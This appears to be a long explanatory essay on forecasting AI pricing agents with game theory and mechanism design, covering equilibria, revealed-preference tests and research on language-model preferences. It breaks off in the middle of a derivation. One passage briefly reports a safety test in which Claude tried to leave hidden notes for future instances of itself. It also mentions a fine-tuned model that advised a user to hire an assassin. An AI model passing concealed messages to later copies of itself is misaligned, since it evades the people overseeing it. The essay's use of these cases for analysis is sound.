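# Predicting the strategic behaviour of AI agents with game theory and mechanism design

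## What game theory and mechanism design need in order to predict behaviour

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that studies how to set the rules of an auction, a market or a vote so that self-interested participants still produce an acceptable result. Economists developed both with people and firms in mind, but they and computer scientists now also apply them to AI agents. These are systems that take actions toward a goal over several steps, usually built around a language model (a neural network trained to continue text).

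An online marketplace operator who is about to let sellers' AI agents set prices would want to know what buyers will end up paying. Amazon is roughly in this position. According to *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026), the company's assistant for sellers now remembers each seller's pricing patterns and can run routine tasks around the clock, including price adjustments, within limits the seller sets. A seller can also connect an outside agent, which may change prices if the seller approves, according to *Amazon Upgrades Seller Assistant With AI Automation* (NDTV Profit, 2026). Approval could be a weak safeguard, because by Amazon's count sellers accept more than 90 percent of the assistant's recommendations, a figure that covers all kinds of recommendations and not only those on price.

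Testing one agent by itself won't settle the operator's question. The agent could do everything its seller asks and buyers could still do badly, because what a seller can charge depends on what the other sellers charge. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, complain that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. One failure they warn of is collusion, which they define as unwelcome cooperation in a competitive setting such as a market.

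### A pricing game

The smallest useful model has two sellers of the same product and two prices, high and low. Each seller picks a price once, without seeing the other's choice. Suppose earnings are in thousands of dollars a week. If both price high, they earn 8 each. If only one prices low, it takes most of the customers and earns 12, and the other earns 2. If both price low, they earn 4 each. In the table, the first number in each cell belongs to seller A.

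| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| A prices high | 8, 8 | 2, 12 |
| A prices low | 12, 2 | 4, 4 |

This is already a game in the technical sense. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the standard definition for a single round: a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and for each player a function that assigns a number to every combination of actions. That number, the payoff, ranks outcomes for the player. Here it is profit, but it could be something else. The forecaster also has to state the information, which is what each player knows when choosing. Here both sellers know the table and neither knows the other's price. A strategy is a full plan for choosing based on that information. Since the sellers observe nothing before choosing, a strategy here is either a single price or a probability for each of the two prices, such as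 choosing the high price one time in three.

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. Suppose the rival prices high with probability q. Pricing high then earns 8q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 6q on average, and pricing low earns 12q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 8q. Pricing low earns 2 + 2q more, which is positive for every q, so it is the best response to anything the rival might do.

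A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. (Low, low) is an equilibrium because a seller who switches to the high price drops from 4 to 2. It is the only equilibrium of this game, which is a prisoner's dilemma. From (high, high), either seller can go from 8 to 12 by cutting its price. From (low, high), the seller with the high price can go from 2 to 4 by cutting it. A seller who mixes the two prices would earn more by always pricing low. The operator's first forecast is therefore that both sellers will price low and earn 4 each, half of what each would earn if both priced high.

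The forecast is weaker than it seems. Garrido-Merchán describes an equilibrium as a point where a story about rational players is self-consistent, without claiming that anyone will reach it. This hardly matters in the pricing game, where a seller can find the low price without thinking about the rival, but it matters a great deal in games where the best action depends on what the other player does. The forecast also holds for only one round, because sellers who meet every day can reward and punish one another, which makes high prices possible again.

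### From a wanted outcome back to the rules

Besides a forecast, a marketplace operator usually wants to know which changes to the fees, the search ranking and the information sellers see would lead to good prices. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes mechanism design as game theory in reverse, in which the designer starts from the outcome she wants and looks for a game that has this outcome as its equilibrium.

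A mechanism is the set of rules that turns players' reports or actions into outcomes and payments. A search ranking can be part of one. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studied rules that give extra exposure to sellers who cut their prices. In the pricing game, such a rule might shift 2 units of profit from the higher-priced seller to the lower-priced one, so that a seller who undercuts earns 14 and the other earns 0. The gain from leaving (high, high) then grows from 4 to 6. In a single round, the best response is still low, as it was before. The rule is meant for sellers who have found some way to keep prices high, and the results for such sellers were mixed. In theory, simple rules helped a lot, even against infinitely patient sellers determined to collude. In simulations with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and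 error, the gains sometimes depended on rules that took a seller's past behaviour into account and treated sellers unequally.

Rules can also do harm, which we can detect with the same arithmetic. Suppose the platform, which earns its money from commissions, charges a fee of 5 to any seller who undercuts another. Undercutting now earns 7, which is less than 8, so (high, high) becomes an equilibrium. (Low, low) remains one, since a seller who leaves it still drops from 4 to 2. In a third equilibrium, each seller prices high with probability 2/3. The fee has made high prices possible, but the equilibrium condition alone does not determine which of the three equilibria will occur.

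Most design problems are harder than this one because the designer doesn't know the table. A player's private characteristics make up its type. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, define an AI agent's type as its preferences, the actions it can take and the information it has. A seller's type includes its cost and its agent's ability to look up a rival's price.

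A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting is a best response under it. Suppose the platform auctions one advertising slot, worth 10 to one seller and 6 to another, who bids 6. If the winner pays its own bid, the first seller does better to bid slightly more than 6 than to bid 10. If the winner pays the other seller's bid, the first seller pays 6 for any bid above 6 and loses the slot with any bid below it, so an honest bid of 10 is a best response. Leonid Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility in 1972, according to the background text for the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics. Bergemann and colleagues require more for AI agents, because an agent acts as well as reports. It must also find it best to do what the mechanism then recommends, and it must not gain by lying first and disobeying afterwards.

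### Two places where a forecast can fail

Every forecast of this kind derives prices from one assumption about what the game is and another about how the players choose, and either assumption can be false.

Predictions depend heavily on how the game is described. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) describes a simulated market in which 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all language-model agents, trade with one another. Each has a private limit, the most it will pay or the least it will accept, and on both sides the limits run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Six buyers have limits of $2.00 or more and six sellers have limits of $2.00 or less, so the theory predicts six trades per round at a price of $2.00. A forecaster who has all 22 limits can work this out, but the agents cannot, because each knows only its own. If the sellers' limits were all actually 50 cents higher than the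 forecaster believed, the right prediction would be five trades per round at $2.25. She would see prices above her forecast and might well suspect collusion, even though the only error was in her figures for the sellers' limits.

An error about payoffs can even change the kind of game. Suppose both sellers have told their agents that a cheap image hurts the brand, and each agent treats pricing low as equivalent to losing 3 units of profit. Undercutting a high price is then worth 9, still more than the 8 from matching it. Matching a low price is worth only 1, less than the 2 from pricing high. The equilibrium at (low, low) disappears, and three others replace it. In two of them, one seller prices low and the other prices high. In the third, each seller chooses its price by tossing a coin. An operator who had counted only profits would have got the equilibria wrong, even with a perfect theory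 of how agents choose.

The model of behaviour can fail too. An agent may misread the table, fall back on a habit from its training text, or choose the better price only most of the time. From outside, these failures look much like errors in the description of the game. An operator who sees a high price can't tell from the price alone whether the agent blundered or followed an instruction to protect a brand. So it helps to settle the description first, using evidence other than the play one is trying to predict.

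### Which part of an AI agent is the player

In a language-model agent, the model produces text, the prompt sets its task, tools let it read market data and post prices, and memory is whatever record of earlier rounds it receives as input. The agent acts on behalf of a principal, which is a person or firm. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models buyers and sellers as principals who choose a mandate, such as a limit on discounts or a cap on spending, and the agents as delegates who carry it out using information of their own.

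The evidence suggests that an agent's pricing depends on more than its underlying model, so the model alone should not be treated as the player. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, had language-model agents compete in a market where the cheapest seller takes all the demand. One set of agents read the raw record of past prices, including the rival's, and set a price every period. These agents kept prices well above the competitive level. Another set read a summary of past results and assigned probabilities to a list of prices only once every 25 or 50 periods. Their prices fell quickly to around the competitive level, although both sets ran on the same broad class of models.

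To find out which difference mattered, the team changed one feature at a time in a related market. Asking for odds instead of a single price left prices high. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the raw record with a summary, changed prices the most. Each variant ran only five times and single runs varied widely, so the effect sizes are rough, but their direction supports treating the whole deployed system as the player. That system includes the instructions, tools and memory as well as the model, so a seller who changes the memory format changes the player.

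Describing a game includes specifying what each player wants, which is hard to determine for an AI agent. Bergemann and colleagues suggest treating an agent's "preferences" as shorthand for coherent choices. They compare the designer to an auctioneer, who can raise revenue without a satisfactory account of how a brain produces a choice. This approach works only to the extent that the agent's choices are coherent.

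### Where a model of behaviour can come from

With the game written down, the forecaster still has to say how the players choose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, sets out the options in its research agenda. They appear in UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* under the heading of bounded rationality, the study of decision-makers with limited time and computing power. The institute's best guesses about how powerful AI systems will behave combine three sources:

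- extrapolation from the behaviour of current, less capable models;
- optimal strategies in a Nash equilibrium, for agents with no limit on computation;
- optimal strategies for agents whose computation is limited.

Extrapolation is attractive because it needs no theory of rationality. The operator runs today's agents in her market and assumes that next year's will behave similarly. But next year's agents will be more capable, and evidence from Bichler and colleagues suggests that even today's agents behave differently when someone changes how the past is presented to them.

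Equilibrium for unbounded agents doesn't go out of date when the model version changes, because it depends on the payoffs and on what the players know and can do. But it may assume more reasoning ability than the players have. When there are several equilibria, as with the undercutting fee, the operator also can't use it to predict which one the players will reach.

A limit on computation makes no difference in the two-price game, which is small enough to solve on paper, but it quickly starts to matter as games grow. Two sellers with 21 possible prices each, the size of a price grid that Bichler and colleagues used, can produce 441 combinations. Ten such sellers can produce about 17 trillion, and no agent will check them one by one. The forecaster then has to guess what shortcuts the agent takes, and her prediction depends on that guess.

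The institute treats its list as incomplete. It also asks whether behavioural economics or some other field would give meaningfully different predictions, and which notion of equilibrium, if any, suits AI agents, since they may be able to show one another their code and so make commitments that people can't. In the meantime, an operator would benefit from basing her forecast on more than one source. For a single round of the pricing game, both kinds of calculation predict low prices, and a trial with current agents would show whether they play that way. If the answers differ, the assumption behind the difference is the one she most needs to test.

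She first writes down the game, including who the players are and what they want. She then picks a model of behaviour that fits the situation, which will differ between an agent that makes a single decision, agents that adjust to past results, and agents that can punish one another over many rounds. She checks the model's assumptions about what the agents know, remember and share. Then she chooses the rules, allowing for uncertainty about the agents' aims and abilities, and tests the forecast in simulation before relying on it in the live market. If the test fails, she rechecks the payoffs before concluding that the agents are irrational.

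## Writing down the game: who the players are and what they want

A forecaster who writes down a game for AI agents can choose as the player the principal, the language model or a single instance, which is one copy of the agent with its own prompt, tools and memory. The choice can reverse her forecast. Suppose one firm owns both seller accounts in the two-price game. If each instance maximises the profit of its own account, both set the low price and the firm collects 8. If the firm is the player, it has both agents set the high price, because it then collects 16, compared with 14 when only one account prices low and 8 when both do.

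The choice of player depends partly on the time span of the forecast. Over a few months, a seller can replace the model, rewrite the prompt or switch the agent off, so the seller, as principal, is the natural player. Over the next hour, the seller will probably do none of this, and the running instance sets the price.

An instance of an AI agent may not last as long as the game. An agent that starts afresh every morning won't benefit tomorrow from a reputation it builds today, but it may still act with the future in mind. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, mention a safety test in which Claude, a model made by Anthropic, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself.

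In a market, the players are usually the sellers rather than the models their agents run on, because the sellers receive the profit. The forecaster still needs to know which agents share a model. Two agents with the same model, prompt and data will tend to choose the same price, which makes the two cells with unequal prices unlikely. Hadfield and Koh point out that mistakes by shopping agents needn't distort market prices if every buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If the buyers' agents all run on one model, their mistakes probably aren't independent, so they add up instead of cancelling out.

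### Four candidates for the payoff

After identifying the players, the modeller assigns each one a payoff. For an AI agent, this could be the reward used in training, the instruction it was given, its principal's interest, or the preferences its choices reveal.

The training reward, the score that the developer's training process tried to raise, is an obvious but imperfect candidate for what an AI agent wants. Developers do build these systems by optimisation, and Hadfield and Koh accept that a system built to reach an objective, given its actions and information, resembles the decision-maker of an economics textbook. But they question what the objective is, because developers don't optimise a single quantity across all the stages of building a model. They first train it to continue text, then fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower goal), for example toward outputs that human raters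 are likely to score highly or that fit a written set of principles. Finally, they add filters and hidden instructions. Even a reward that a developer writes down can't cover every situation, just as an employment contract can't list everything an employee should do.

They conclude that although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". In one of their examples, a model that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin, though nobody had trained it to give such advice. Their argument implies that we can't infer an agent's payoffs from its training process. It is equally compatible with an agent that has a hidden goal and one that has no stable goal. "Optimiser" may describe the training process better than the resulting agent.

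The instruction is the easiest candidate to read, but it leaves things out. "Earn as much as you can", for example, doesn't tell an agent how much risk to take. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the risk preferences that models have of their own. They gave twelve models menus of assets, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of how much the return varies), and made them answer with a single letter. Every model was risk averse, but the degree varied between models and between developers.

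Such differences can change a decision. Suppose an agent must choose between an asset with an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and one with an expected return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent. A common formula values an asset at its expected return minus r/2 times the variance, where r measures risk aversion. The formula values the two assets equally when r is about 4.7, so under the same instruction, an agent with r = 3 buys the riskier asset and an agent with r = 6 buys the safer one. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open model toward chosen levels of risk tolerance, and its choices matched the targets closely. A principal who can't describe the trade-off they want may therefore be able to train an agent to make it.

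The principal's interest is what the seller or buyer actually wants. For a firm, profit is a fair approximation. A household's preferences about flights are harder to specify, and the agent often has to guess them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, examined a common way of guessing, which is to have a language model estimate how much the person would pay for each item. If the model's estimates are $300 for one flight and $240 for another, its estimate of the value of swapping the second for the first should be $60. Six models' estimates for flights, apartments and hotels were persistently inconsistent by large amounts, and no single utility function (economists' name for a payoff function) could reproduce them. An agent that acts faithfully on such estimates may therefore pursue a payoff that differs from its principal's.

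That leaves the preferences revealed by the agent's own choices. The forecaster watches what the agent picks and looks for payoffs that would make those picks best. With a long record of play, she could also look for payoffs under which no single fixed price would have earned the agent much more. Both methods require the agent's choices to fit some payoff function, which economists have a way to test.

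### How a revealed-preference test works

Suppose a chooser has 100 points to spend on two goods, A and B, and repeats the task at different prices. In one round, A costs 1 point and B costs 2, and the chooser buys 20 units of A and 40 of B. In another, A costs 2 and B costs 1, and the chooser buys 40 of A and 20 of B. Each purchase uses all 100 points.

At the first round's prices, the bundle with 40 of A would have cost 40 + 40 = 80 points, leaving 20 points unspent, but the chooser took the bundle with 20 of A. At the second round's prices, the bundle with 20 of A would also have cost 80 points, but the chooser took the one with 40. If more of each good is better, no payoff function can produce both choices, since each bundle would have to rank strictly above the other.

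With more rounds the contradiction can run through several bundles, so the full procedure is:

1. Record the prices and the chosen bundle in every round.
2. For every pair of rounds, check whether the chooser could have afforded the other round's bundle. If so, the choice reveals a preference for the chosen bundle, and a strict one if the other bundle would have left points over.
3. Link the preferences into chains. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z.
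4. Look for a chain that puts X above Z although some round shows a strict preference for Z over X.

Choices without such a contradiction satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). By Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem, choices satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains all of them.

The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the violations are. To calculate it, researchers shrink every budget in the comparisons by the same fraction until the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 80 of the 100 points, so the contradiction disappears when the budgets shrink to 80, and the index is 0.80. An index of 1 means the choices had no violations.

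A perfect score shows only that some payoff function fits the agent's choices. An agent that always spends half its points on each good would get a perfect score, whatever its principal wanted.

### Evidence that models choose consistently

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran this test on GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model. They did 100 runs of 25 rounds, with random prices, for each of four kinds of choice: two risky assets, money today or in a month, money for oneself or for a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. Depending on the kind of choice, 81 to 95 of the 100 runs had no violations, and the average index was at least 0.997. People who did the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. The test wasn't trivially easy, since 99.9 percent of simulated choosers who picked at random violated GARP.

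The scores fell when the prompt changed. The original prompts stated how many units one point buys. When the prompts instead stated how many points one unit costs, which leaves the budgets the same, the averages fell to between 0.698 and 0.901. When the model had to pick from 11 listed options, they fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. People's scores also fell, but by less. These drops matter more for forecasting than the original high scores, because a live market may well present prices in the less favourable format.

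The original test was also fairly short, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that it used only two goods and relatively few budgets. The same paper reports a separate finding by Wen that models satisfy GARP much less often when assigned an expert role, such as economist. But people do badly on longer tests too. In an experiment that *GARP-EFM* (2026) reanalysed, only 20 of 154 consumers satisfied GARP over 50 choices. Economists still model people with payoffs, so an agent's failure on a long test isn't a reason to stop modelling it that way.

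Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for consistency across a much wider range of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. The models had to answer A or B, and the team averaged over both orders of presentation. It then fitted a random utility model, in which each outcome's utility has an average μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

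P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 percent of the time.

The fit was better in larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. The team also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many options, but a forecaster relying on the fitted utilities would still have been wrong in more than a third of these cases.

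### Evidence against stable preferences

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the preferences a model expresses depend on how the question is asked. They gave five models 180 survey questions and varied only the format, either reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of the answer's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data.

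They also retested one of the best-known findings of Mazeika and colleagues, that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued lives in some countries above lives in others. When GPT-4o had to favour one country in each pair, it again ranked the countries unequally. When the scale included "no preference", it chose that option for every pair.

Mazeika and colleagues also allow for indifference, so this result is less damaging than it sounds. If a model answers "A" whichever order the options come in, they treat it as having no preference. The disagreement is over whether the leanings a model shows under a forced choice are real preferences. A forecaster can mostly avoid this question by testing the agent with the options it will have in the market, including doing nothing.

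Khan and colleagues found that steering also worked badly when they prompted models to answer as people from particular countries would. With a prompt adapted from earlier research, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was on average 6.14 times the gap between different countries' answers. A prompt tuned by software reduced this to 1.94 times. Imitating a whole culture is much harder than following an order to maximise profit, so I wouldn't apply these ratios to pricing agents. But they give a principal reason to check whether the agent is pursuing the payoff described in its prompt.

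Tests by Buchanan and Foster (2026) suggest that the order of a model's preferences is steadier than their strength. Models ranked assets consistently and almost never chose one that was worse in every respect. But moving an option within the menu, or adding a clearly inferior third asset, could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. This changes the choice only when the two are nearly equal in value, as neighbouring prices on a grid often are.

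*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether the remaining inconsistency is noise around a single ranking. If it were, a model that chooses x over y 70 percent of the time and y over z 60 percent of the time should choose x over z at least 70 percent of the time. Models broke this rule more often than sampling error would explain, and several rankings together predicted their choices better than one. Such an agent might follow different rankings in different contexts, and a single payoff table would average those rankings together.

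An agent's consistent ranking of outcomes may also have no effect on how well it works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Each prompt promised that if the text won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Text written after a plain appeal to work hard won 76.8 percent of its comparisons, so the models could do better and the judges could tell. The promises were only words in a prompt, and a real reward might have a different effect. Still, a designer who plans to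 motivate an agent with an outcome it ranks highly should first check that offering the outcome changes what the agent does.

Choices with consequences seem to be better evidence of a model's preferences than its own statements. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose among actions with uncertain outcomes. Preferences inferred from these choices described the models' later actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that some earlier experiments called a preference "revealed" when the model had only answered a hypothetical question, so it tests choices between real tasks. The marketplace operator would therefore infer the agent's payoffs from the prices it sets in a realistic copy of her market, and expect those payoffs to hold only for that market and that prompt.

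### When principals choose what their agents maximise

A seller can choose what its agent maximises, and the seller's true profit may not be the best choice. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models rival firms whose owners set their managers' incentives before the managers compete. It shows that owners generally gain by rewarding something other than profit alone. A seller can get the same effect by giving its AI agent a false figure for its costs.

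Suppose two sellers of the same product choose quantities q₁ and q₂. The market price is P = 12 − Q, where Q = q₁ + q₂, and each unit really costs 3. The sellers tell their agents that the costs are k₁ and k₂. Agent 1 then maximises (12 − q₁ − q₂ − k₁)q₁, so its best response is q₁ = (12 − k₁ − q₂)/2. Solving this together with the same condition for agent 2 gives

q₁ = (12 − 2k₁ + k₂)/3.

Seller 1's true profit is (P − 3)q₁, which equals (1 + (k₁ + k₂)/3) × (12 − 2k₁ + k₂)/3. It is highest at k₁ = (6 − k₂)/4. If the rival honestly reports k₂ = 3, seller 1's best report is 0.75. If both sellers choose their reports this way, each reports 1.2.

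| Costs told to the agents | Quantities | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 9 and 9 |
| 0.75 and 3 | 4.5 and 2.25 | 5.25 | 10.125 and about 5.06 |
| 1.2 and 1.2 | 3.6 and 3.6 | 4.80 | 6.48 and 6.48 |

The false report raises the seller's profit because it makes the seller's own agent produce more, and the rival's agent responds by producing less. If the rival's agent stayed at 3 units, the seller who reported 0.75 would earn only about 7.73, less than with an honest report. The rival's agent has to adjust to the larger quantity, for instance over repeated play, but it doesn't have to see the report. When both sellers misreport, both earn less than if they had been honest, and buyers gain from the lower price.

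Buyers lose when the sellers set prices instead. Suppose the products differ a little, seller 1 sells 12 − 2p₁ + p₂ units, seller 2's demand has the same form, and each unit again costs 3. If both sellers tell their agents the true cost, the agents charge 6 and each seller earns 18. If both choose their reports strategically, each reports a cost of about 3.41, and prices rise to about 6.27 and profits to about 18.74. A higher reported cost raises the agent's price, and the rival's agent responds by raising its own. The marketplace operator would then see higher prices than under truthful reports, even though every agent follows its instructions and no seller has contacted another.

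In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2022), Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan consider agents that learn from repeated play. They treat the users' reports to these agents as moves in a game between the users, and show that users generally have an incentive to misreport. Their *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2022) shows that users can gain by misreporting their values to their own learning agents in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, even though an honest bid is a best response in that auction. If the winner pays its own bid instead, users do best to tell their agents the truth. A designer who picks an auction because it makes honest bidding optimal could therefore give users a reason to mislead their agents.

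Hadfield and Koh apply the same reasoning to bargaining, where a principal often gains from a delegate who is less desperate for a deal. A principal faces practical limits on how stubborn a human delegate they can hire, but could in theory set an AI agent's preferences almost freely. If both sides choose very stubborn agents, they may destroy the surplus they were bargaining over.

The principal also chooses the agent's model and tools. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) gives an example in which two parties choose agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, costly model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices. Whatever the other party does, the first does best with the cheap model, and the second does best with the cheap model and the tool. Each ends up with 3.90. If both had used strong models without the tool, the first would have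 earned 3.91 and the second 4.23.

In all these cases the forecaster solves the agents' game first, for every combination of goals or designs that the principals might choose. The resulting profits become the payoffs in the principals' game. If principals rarely revise their agents, she can skip that second game and take the agents' current goals or designs as given.

### What to fix before predicting anything

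Actions are harder to list for a language-model agent than for a pricing algorithm, because the agent can write any text and may have tools that do more than set a price. A forecast can be wrong because the list leaves out one action. Suppose sellers in the two-price game can also keep the listed price high and give a coupon at checkout. A seller with a coupon earns 13 against a high price, 6 against a low one and 5 against another coupon. Against a rival's coupon, pricing low earns 3 and pricing high earns 1. The coupon is the best response to whatever the rival does, so both sellers use it. An operator who records only listed prices sees two high prices and suspects collusion, although the sellers are competing through discounts.

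She can keep the list manageable by starting from the agent's tools and permissions. It should include every tool call or message that could change someone's profit, but she can group those with the same effect. The table lists the other things she has to specify, each with a sign that she may have got it wrong. Each sign can have other causes, so it is only a reason to recheck the entry.

| What to fix | In the pricing market | Sign of a mistake |
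|---|---|---|
| Players | Group accounts by owner, and note which agents share a model | Accounts listed as rivals never undercut one another |
| Actions | List every tool call or message that can change a profit | Profits don't match the recorded prices |
| Payoffs | Infer them from choices in the market's own format, and compare them with profit | The agent keeps passing up gains that its data plainly show |
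| Information | Write down what each agent can observe when it chooses | Prices respond to something the agent supposedly can't see |
| Timing | Record who moves first and whether the sellers will meet again | An agent gives up profit now and earns it back later |
| Control over goals | Find out whether principals can change instructions, models or tools | Prices fit a cost that differs from the one in the seller's books |

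## Predicting a single decision by an agent of limited rationality

After listing the players, actions and payoffs, the forecaster needs a rule for predicting choices from payoffs. In the two-price game, almost any rule predicts the low price, because it is best whatever the rival does. The rule matters more when the best action depends on what the other player does, and most when being predictable puts a player at a disadvantage. For example, if a marketplace spot-checks sellers for counterfeits in a predictable way, sellers who know they won't be checked can cheat safely.

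The standard small example is asymmetric matching pennies. Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right, without seeing each other's choice. Row does better at Top-Left and Bottom-Right, and Column does better in the other two cells. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If the 8 were a 2, neither player would have a reason to favour one action. The 8 gives Row an obvious reason to play Top, but Column can see this too and would respond by playing Right.

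### Mixed Nash equilibrium

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium here, because in every cell one player gains by switching. Both players therefore have to randomise. Let p be the probability that Row plays Top and q the probability that Column plays Left. A player is willing to mix only if both actions earn the same, so each player's probabilities must leave the other player indifferent:

Column: 2 − p from Left = 1 + p from Right, so p = 1/2

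Row: 1 + 7q from Top = 2 − q from Bottom, so q = 1/8

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, however large the prize. If the prize is k instead of 8, Column plays Left with probability 1/k. The game is a good test of equilibrium play because raising Row's prize should change Column's behaviour but not Row's.

This forecast needs no data beyond the payoff table, but it assumes that both players always choose their best response, know each other's probabilities and can randomise. It suits agents that have a source of random numbers and face opponents who would exploit a pattern. It's also the natural starting point when nobody has yet seen the agents play.

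### Logit quantal response equilibrium

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced this model in 1995 to allow for mistakes. Players choose better actions more often but not always, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. A player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λ·v(a)) / Σ exp(λ·v(b)),

where the sum runs over all of the player's actions b. Here v(a) is the expected payoff of a, given the other player's actual probabilities, and λ measures sensitivity to payoffs. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely. In matching pennies, play approaches the Nash mix as λ grows.

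Top earns 8q − 1 more than Bottom, and Left earns 1 − 2p more than Right, so the equilibrium has to satisfy both of these equations:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(8q − 1)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p)))

With λ = 1 and a starting value of q = 0.5, Top is ahead by 3, which gives p = 0.95. Left is then behind by about 0.91, which gives q = 0.29. Substituting 0.29 into the first equation gives p = 0.79, then q = 0.36, then p = 0.87. The changes get smaller, and the values converge to p ≈ 0.84 and q ≈ 0.33. There, Top is ahead by 1.68, so the odds on Top are exp(1.68) ≈ 5.4 to 1, which matches p ≈ 0.84.

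The forecaster estimates λ by finding the value that makes past choices most likely. Those choices should come from games with similar stakes, because λ depends on the units of the payoffs. If every payoff in the table is multiplied by ten while λ stays at 1, the model predicts Top 0.60 and Left 0.13, close to the Nash mix. The model works best when an agent's choices vary and it rarely makes errors that greatly reduce its payoff.

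### Level-k reasoning and cognitive hierarchy

Both of the models above require each player to be right about the other's probabilities. Level-k reasoning drops this requirement. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, such as tossing a coin. Everyone else best responds to an opponent one level lower:

a(k) = best response to a(k − 1).

A level-1 Row facing a Column that tosses a coin earns 4.5 on average from Top and 1.5 from Bottom, so it plays Top. A level-1 Column facing a Row that tosses a coin is indifferent between its two moves. If the level-1 Column then chooses by tossing a coin, a level-2 Row still plays Top. A level-2 Column expects Row to play Top, so it plays Right. A level-3 Row expects Column to play Right, so it switches to Bottom.

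In a cognitive hierarchy, players best respond to a mixture of all lower levels. If f(h) is the share of level-h players in the population, a level-k player believes that its opponent is at level h with probability

f(h) / (f(0) + … + f(k − 1)).

Forecasters often assume that players' levels follow a Poisson distribution, f(h) = e^(−τ)·τ^h / h!, so they only need to estimate the average level τ. With τ = 1.5, about 22 percent of players are at level 0 and 33 percent at level 1. Every Row player at level 1 or above plays Top, and every Column player at level 2 or above plays Right, so the model predicts Top with probability 0.89 and Left with probability 0.28.

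The forecaster has to choose the level-0 rule and estimate the levels, preferably from games in which each level picks a different action. These models suit first encounters, where an agent has to guess what a stranger will do without having had any feedback.

### Correlated quantal response equilibrium

Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, drop a different assumption, that players randomise independently. They start from correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution of play in which no player gains by departing from the action drawn for it. (Some ways of learning from past results lead there.) The usual picture has a mediator who draws a cell and privately tells each player its own action. The gain from playing b when told to play a, weighted by how often this happens, is

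G(a → b) = Σ ρ(a, s)·[u(b, s) − u(a, s)],

where the sum runs over the other players' actions s, and ρ is the joint probability. In a correlated equilibrium no such gain is positive. Zhao and colleagues allow each gain to be as large as a slack γ(a) ≥ 0, with a separate slack for every action of every player. Many distributions can satisfy these conditions, so the model picks the one with the highest entropy, −Σ ρ log ρ, which is the most even one. They prove that there is exactly one for any set of slacks.

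In matching pennies, with TL for the probability of Top-Left and so on, the conditions are:

- Row, told Top: TR − 7·TL ≤ γ(Top)
- Row, told Bottom: 7·BL − BR ≤ γ(Bottom)
- Column, told Left: TL − BL ≤ γ(Left)
- Column, told Right: BR − TR ≤ γ(Right)

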